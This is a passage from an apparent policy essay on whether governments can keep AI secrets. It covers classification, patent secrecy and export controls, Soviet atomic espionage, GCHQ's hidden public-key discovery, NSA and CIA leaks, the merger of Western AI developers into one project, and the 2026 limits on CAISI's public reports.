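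DeepSeek V4-Pro is an open release, so the US government can download it and keep it indefinitely, but it has no clear right to keep a copy of a closed model from a company in California. A democratic government can therefore have fuller access to a published Chinese model than to its own companies' best models, though it learns nothing this way about the models DeepSeek has not published.

The evidence so far indicates that China's government can force access to AI development more easily than democratic governments can, but nobody has shown that it usually knows more or knows sooner. Britain and the United States also differ so much that whether a government is democratic is a poor guide to what it can see.

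Researchers could settle the question by taking perhaps ten important models from each country, including unreleased ones, and comparing how and how soon officials got reliable test results. The common assumption would be largely right if Chinese officials typically got the results within days and American officials got them only at a review before release, but wrong if both typically got them when the company chose to share them.

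A record of refusals would help too. It would show how often officials made requests, how often companies refused or handed over less than they had, and what happened next. Congress or the British tribunal could obtain this information for their own countries and publish totals. For China, researchers would have to rely on leaked instructions and former employees who had moved abroad. These former employees might be unusually critical of the government, and the travel limits will make them harder to find.

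## Whether governments can keep the secrets they hold

People who doubt that companies can keep foreign spies out often want the state to help, by ordering developers to keep certain research secret or by moving it into government facilities. The US government already has some AI secrets, such as the results of CAISI's tests and a copy of o3's weights at Los Alamos. How well the US and Britain have kept other secrets gives some idea of how well governments could protect more AI secrets.

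### The tools of official secrecy

| Tool | Reach over private AI research today | What would extend it |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Only research the government owns, pays for or controls | A contract with the developer, or a new law |
| Clearances and need-to-know access | Only staff who handle classified information | A contract with the developer, or a new law |
| Patent secrecy orders | Inventions for which a developer seeks a patent | A new law |
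| Secrecy from creation | Data on nuclear weapons and their fuel | A new law, which would face a free-speech challenge |
| Export controls | Unpublished technology that the Commerce Department chooses to control | Usually just a new regulation |

Under a 2009 executive order, officials mark information Confidential, Secret or Top Secret according to the damage its disclosure could do to national security. To read it, a person must have a clearance and need the information for their work. The government grants clearances after checking people's finances, foreign contacts and past conduct. Officials can classify their own test results, including the NSA's benchmark of hacking ability, but not a training method that a company developed with its own money. Defence contractors agree to these rules in their contracts, and an AI developer could do the same.

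Patent secrecy orders can cover private inventions. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency objects to publication, the office withholds the patent and issues a renewable one-year order to keep the invention secret. An inventor who disobeys risks two years in prison. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, received an order covering a cipher device he had helped invent. The university protested, and the government soon withdrew the order. An AI developer can avoid such an order by not applying for a patent, and companies already tend to keep their best training methods as trade secrets.

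The strictest rule applies to nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about their design is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even someone who has never worked for the government. In 1979 officials persuaded a judge to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing a hydrogen bomb article written from public sources and interviews. They dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court decided whether the rule violates free speech. If an AI model worked out a new nuclear bomb design on a company's servers, the rule would cover the design but not the method used to train the model.

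Export controls are the easiest restriction to apply to AI developers now. The Commerce Department can require a company to get a licence before it sends controlled technology abroad or shares it with a foreign citizen in the United States who is not a permanent resident. In January 2025 the department issued a rule controlling the weights of the largest closed models, then dropped it in May, days before most companies had to comply. In June 2026 it used its export control powers against two Anthropic models. Published information is exempt, but frontier developers no longer publish much of their best work. A licence requirement for training methods could stop many of a developer's foreign researchers from doing their jobs until the department granted licences for them.

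None of these tools is enough by itself to keep a secret. A company or an agency can mark a file as classified and still store it insecurely.

### How Soviet agents got the bomb

The Manhattan Project, the US programme that built the first atomic bombs, had guarded sites, censored mail and strict rules about who could know what. It employed about 125,000 people at its peak. Fewer than one employee in a thousand was a Soviet spy, but the spies passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material.

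Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and Communist who had fled to Britain, was already spying for the Soviet Union when he joined the Manhattan Project with a British team. The Americans relied on British assurances about him. Ted Hall, a 19-year-old physicist, approached the Soviets on his own initiative in 1944. Each man gave them the design of the implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it starts a chain reaction. Because the two independent accounts agreed, Soviet officials could be more confident that the design was not American disinformation.

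The stolen bomb design was especially useful because the Soviet Union was short of good uranium ore. The United States and Britain had bought up most of the best supplies. A simpler type of bomb needed a large amount of enriched uranium, but the stolen design used plutonium, which the Soviets could make from their poorer ore. The theft therefore weakened the policy of controlling uranium supplies, much as stolen training methods could weaken US controls on AI chips.

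Several weaknesses helped the spies:

- The FBI and army intelligence shared responsibility for catching them and did not get on.
- The project needed nearly every good physicist it could find, and many of them had left-wing sympathies.
- Its director, General Leslie Groves, put much of his effort into hiding the project from Congress and the public.
- At Los Alamos, the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, insisted that scientists discuss their work across teams because this made it go faster. It also let Fuchs and Hall learn more than their own jobs required.

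The Soviet Union tested a copy of the American implosion bomb in August 1949. The historian David Holloway thinks the Soviets could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying, which would mean the theft saved two to three years. Michael Gordin, another historian, doubts that it saved any time, because Soviet scientists checked the stolen data so laboriously, but he agrees that it greatly reduced their uncertainty. The US government also helped them by publishing the Smyth Report in August 1945, an official account of the project that showed which methods were worth pursuing.

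Holloway's estimate is a judgement, but a plausible one, because checking a working design is usually easier than inventing one. In AI, two or three years of algorithmic progress at RAND's estimated rate would be equivalent to having 8 to 23 times as many chips.

The government caught Fuchs only after its codebreakers deciphered wartime Soviet telegrams. He confessed in January 1950, five months after the Soviet test. The same telegrams identified Hall, but prosecutors could not use them in court without revealing that the United States had broken the code, and he was never charged.

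### A secret that held for 27 years

British intelligence kept a mathematical discovery secret for 27 years. In 1970 James Ellis, who worked for GCHQ, realised that two people could exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key. The recipient could publish one key for locking messages and keep another private for unlocking them. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical way to do this in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another soon afterwards. GCHQ told the NSA but did not tell the public until December 1997.

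The discovery was easier to keep secret because few people knew about it, it fitted on a few pages and GCHQ hardly used it. No factory, purchase or new device gave outsiders a reason to ask questions.

But outsiders made the same discovery on their own. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in 1976, and three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a method much like Cocks's in 1977. GCHQ kept its secret for 27 years, but its lead lasted only about six. Others would probably rediscover AI insights too, since several well-funded companies work on the same problems. A state could therefore lose its advantage within a year or two even if nothing leaked.

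### The leaks of 2016 and 2017

US intelligence agencies have lost some of their most dangerous software. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools it had obtained from the NSA. The following April it released EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Microsoft had issued a fix a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. In May, hackers whom the US and British governments linked to North Korea used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files. It infected more than 200,000 computers and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts.

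No one has publicly established how the Shadow Brokers got the tools. Investigators looking for the source found that Harold Martin, an NSA contractor, had about 50 terabytes of data at home, some of it highly classified. He had collected it over about 20 years. Prosecutors never charged him with giving any of it to the group.

In March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing hacking tools and documents from the CIA. Joshua Schulte, a CIA software engineer, had copied them about a year earlier. An internal review found that staff shared administrators' passwords, that the agency had no effective controls on portable storage devices, and that it had prioritized building new tools over protecting them. Because the system kept poor records, the reviewers could only estimate the loss at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. They thought the CIA might never have noticed the theft if WikiLeaks had not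 published the material.

Schulte and Martin both had clearances and worked with classified systems. Martin's collection was as large as the weights of a frontier model, and Schulte's may have been. Their cases weaken the assumption that weights would automatically be safe inside an intelligence agency. The agencies may be able to protect weights now, because the CIA system lacked basic measures that RAND would expect at its middle security levels, and the agency has had years to improve. But a leak of weights would be harder to repair than the flaw in Windows, which Microsoft could fix, because nobody can disable every copy of a leaked model.

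The clearance system has also leaked. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people. The records included details of debts and foreign relatives, which an intelligence service can use to choose whom to approach. If the government required clearances for AI researchers, it would have to collect the same information about them.

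### One government project or several companies

Some people want to merge the leading Western developers into one project under the US government. Aschenbrenner expected something like this. The security argument is that the government would have fewer systems to guard, could spend more on each, and could use its own vetting and intelligence.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, examines this argument in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). It agrees that one project would probably have stronger security if nothing else changed, but argues that a merger would signal to China that the United States was serious about building AGI. China might then try harder to steal the weights and start sooner. Some kinds of exposure also depend on the total number of people and buildings, so a very large project could offer spies more ways in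 than several small ones.

A reader replied that the fair comparison was between one project and several companies with the same total resources. In that case, a single project could check one set of software instead of three slightly different ones. Forethought's researchers answered that the government might merge the companies to expand them. In their example, three companies with 100 employees each become a project with 1,000.

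How much this matters depends on the vetting. Suppose each employee has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking, independently of the others. With 300 employees, the chance of at least one leak is about 26%, and with 1,000 it is about 63%. To bring the larger project back to 26%, vetting would have to cut each person's chance of leaking to about three in 10,000. A leak could also reveal more, because the three companies' methods would be in the same organisation. Dividing the project into compartments could limit this, but would sacrifice some of the benefits of combining the teams.

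Vetting can also drive away the people it is meant to check. In 1950 the US government withdrew the clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist, because it suspected him of being a Communist. It never proved that he was a spy. He left for China in 1955 and later led its missile programme.

The reader also argued that early theft would do less harm because the stolen models would be weaker. Forethought's researchers accepted this but worried that early attacks would leave less time to build defences before the models became dangerous. They concluded that a single project's weights would be harder to steal, but that thieves would have a stronger motive. A merger might therefore do more to stop criminals and weaker states than to stop China, which has the skill and would have the strongest reason to try.

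The government could instead provide strong security for several companies, or require them to have it. Forethought sees no reason in principle why this would fail, but notes that its researchers are not security experts. This option would preserve competition and avoid advertising a single national project. It would also leave several sites to defend, and a spy could target the weakest.

Forethought's best guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that merging AI projects into one would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. A single project would have no rival companies with the skill to notice misconduct and a motive to expose it. It would also work more closely with the government, leaving each less able to restrain the other. Forethought suggests limiting a central project to the main training and safety tests, with private companies adapting and selling its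 models. It also suggests ways to stop one developer from getting too far ahead, such as requiring that developer to sell the weights of its older models to competitors. This would reduce the developer's power, but each sale would create another copy of the weights to guard.

### What official secrecy costs

The Manhattan Project shows how secrecy can weaken democratic control. In 1943 the war secretary asked Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in military spending, to stop looking into the project's factories, and Truman did. He learned the full story only after becoming president in April 1945, less than four months before he had to decide how to use the bomb.

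Secrecy can also make allies repeat each other's work. In 1946 Congress largely stopped the United States from sharing nuclear secrets with Britain, although British scientists had helped build the bomb. Britain spent the next six years developing its own bomb.

The clearest recent example in AI is from June 2026, when the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model tests while the government carried out that month's executive order. The instruction came amid concern that people could use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. According to the Journal's reporting, as relayed by Gizmodo, some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI already did.

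Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected later that month in a letter to Cairncross and the president's science adviser. Budd (2026) supported the NSA's role in testing but wanted CAISI to continue its work alongside the agency and publish "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had warned businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models.

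A detailed report could show attackers which model to use and what to try, which is a good reason to withhold some results. That risk is a weaker reason to withhold overall scores or test methods, which outside researchers need to spot mistakes. The executive order also made the NSA's benchmark secret, so neither set of tests would get much outside checking.

The halt was not complete. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report published on 8 July, found that the Chinese model's hacking ability was similar to that of a Claude model released four months earlier. Later that month, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), about Moonshot AI's new model. A later item on NIST's website concerns GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. The centre has also asked for comments on draft guidance about measuring how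 much AI helps people with a task.

All three reports are about Chinese models, although in 2024 the centre's predecessor published test results for models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Even the reports on Chinese models reportedly became narrower. In August Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, complained that they no longer covered propaganda and censorship, and asked the commerce secretary to explain why officials had blocked reports.

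By November the centre had a new name and no permanent director. It had also stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, but that claim is too broad given the July reports. Critics feared the White House could alter or tone down the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others thought closer ties to the president might bring it more attention and money. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

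The government has disclosed little about which companies take part in the August framework for reviewing models or what legal authority it relies on, according to Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). On 7 August, the non-profit group asked four agencies for the framework's text under the Freedom of Information Act, and it sued on 1 September. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) argued that the records would be useful for only weeks, partly because Congress might have to vote by 30 September on legal protections that the Gold Eagle clearinghouse needed.

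The first 132 pages arrived quickly, but officials had blacked out almost everything. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) quoted the group's lead lawyer warning that secret criteria invite corruption and avoidable mistakes. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the White House cyber office later refused to hand over key documents.

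According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*, the White House argues in its defence that parts of the framework need to stay secret and that national security tests may involve classified information. That could justify hiding test questions and results, but it does not explain why the public cannot know who takes part or what legal authority the government is using, unless those details are also sensitive.

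### Safer from whom

Moving AI secrets into government facilities would probably protect them better against criminals, competitors and most foreign states. Classified networks have no ordinary connection to the internet, and someone who leaks from them faces a long prison sentence. The benefit is less certain against China or Russia, which already devote their best spies to such networks. It is also uncertain against insiders who, like Hall and Snowden, leak because they think they are doing right and not for money.

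The home government would gain access, so the move would not help a developer keep secrets from it. Congress and the public might learn less than they do now.

Government custody would protect model weights more than insights, because insights stay in researchers' memories and others may rediscover them. For the weights to be fully protected, the company would have to give up its own copy or secure it as well as the government does. Suppose a company has an 85% chance of keeping its weights safe for two years, and a government laboratory with a second copy has a 90% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance that both copies stay safe is about 77%. Giving the government a copy would then make theft more likely, even though the government is better at security.

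A direct comparison would be more informative than these old cases. The same team of testers could try to steal decoy weights from a leading developer and from a classified government site. An inspector general could publish the number of successful thefts and how many the staff noticed, without describing the methods. If the testers succeeded in 12 of 20 attempts at the company and 2 of 20 at the government site, the case for moving the weights to the government site would be strong. If the results were similar, improving the company's security would make more sense than moving the weights.
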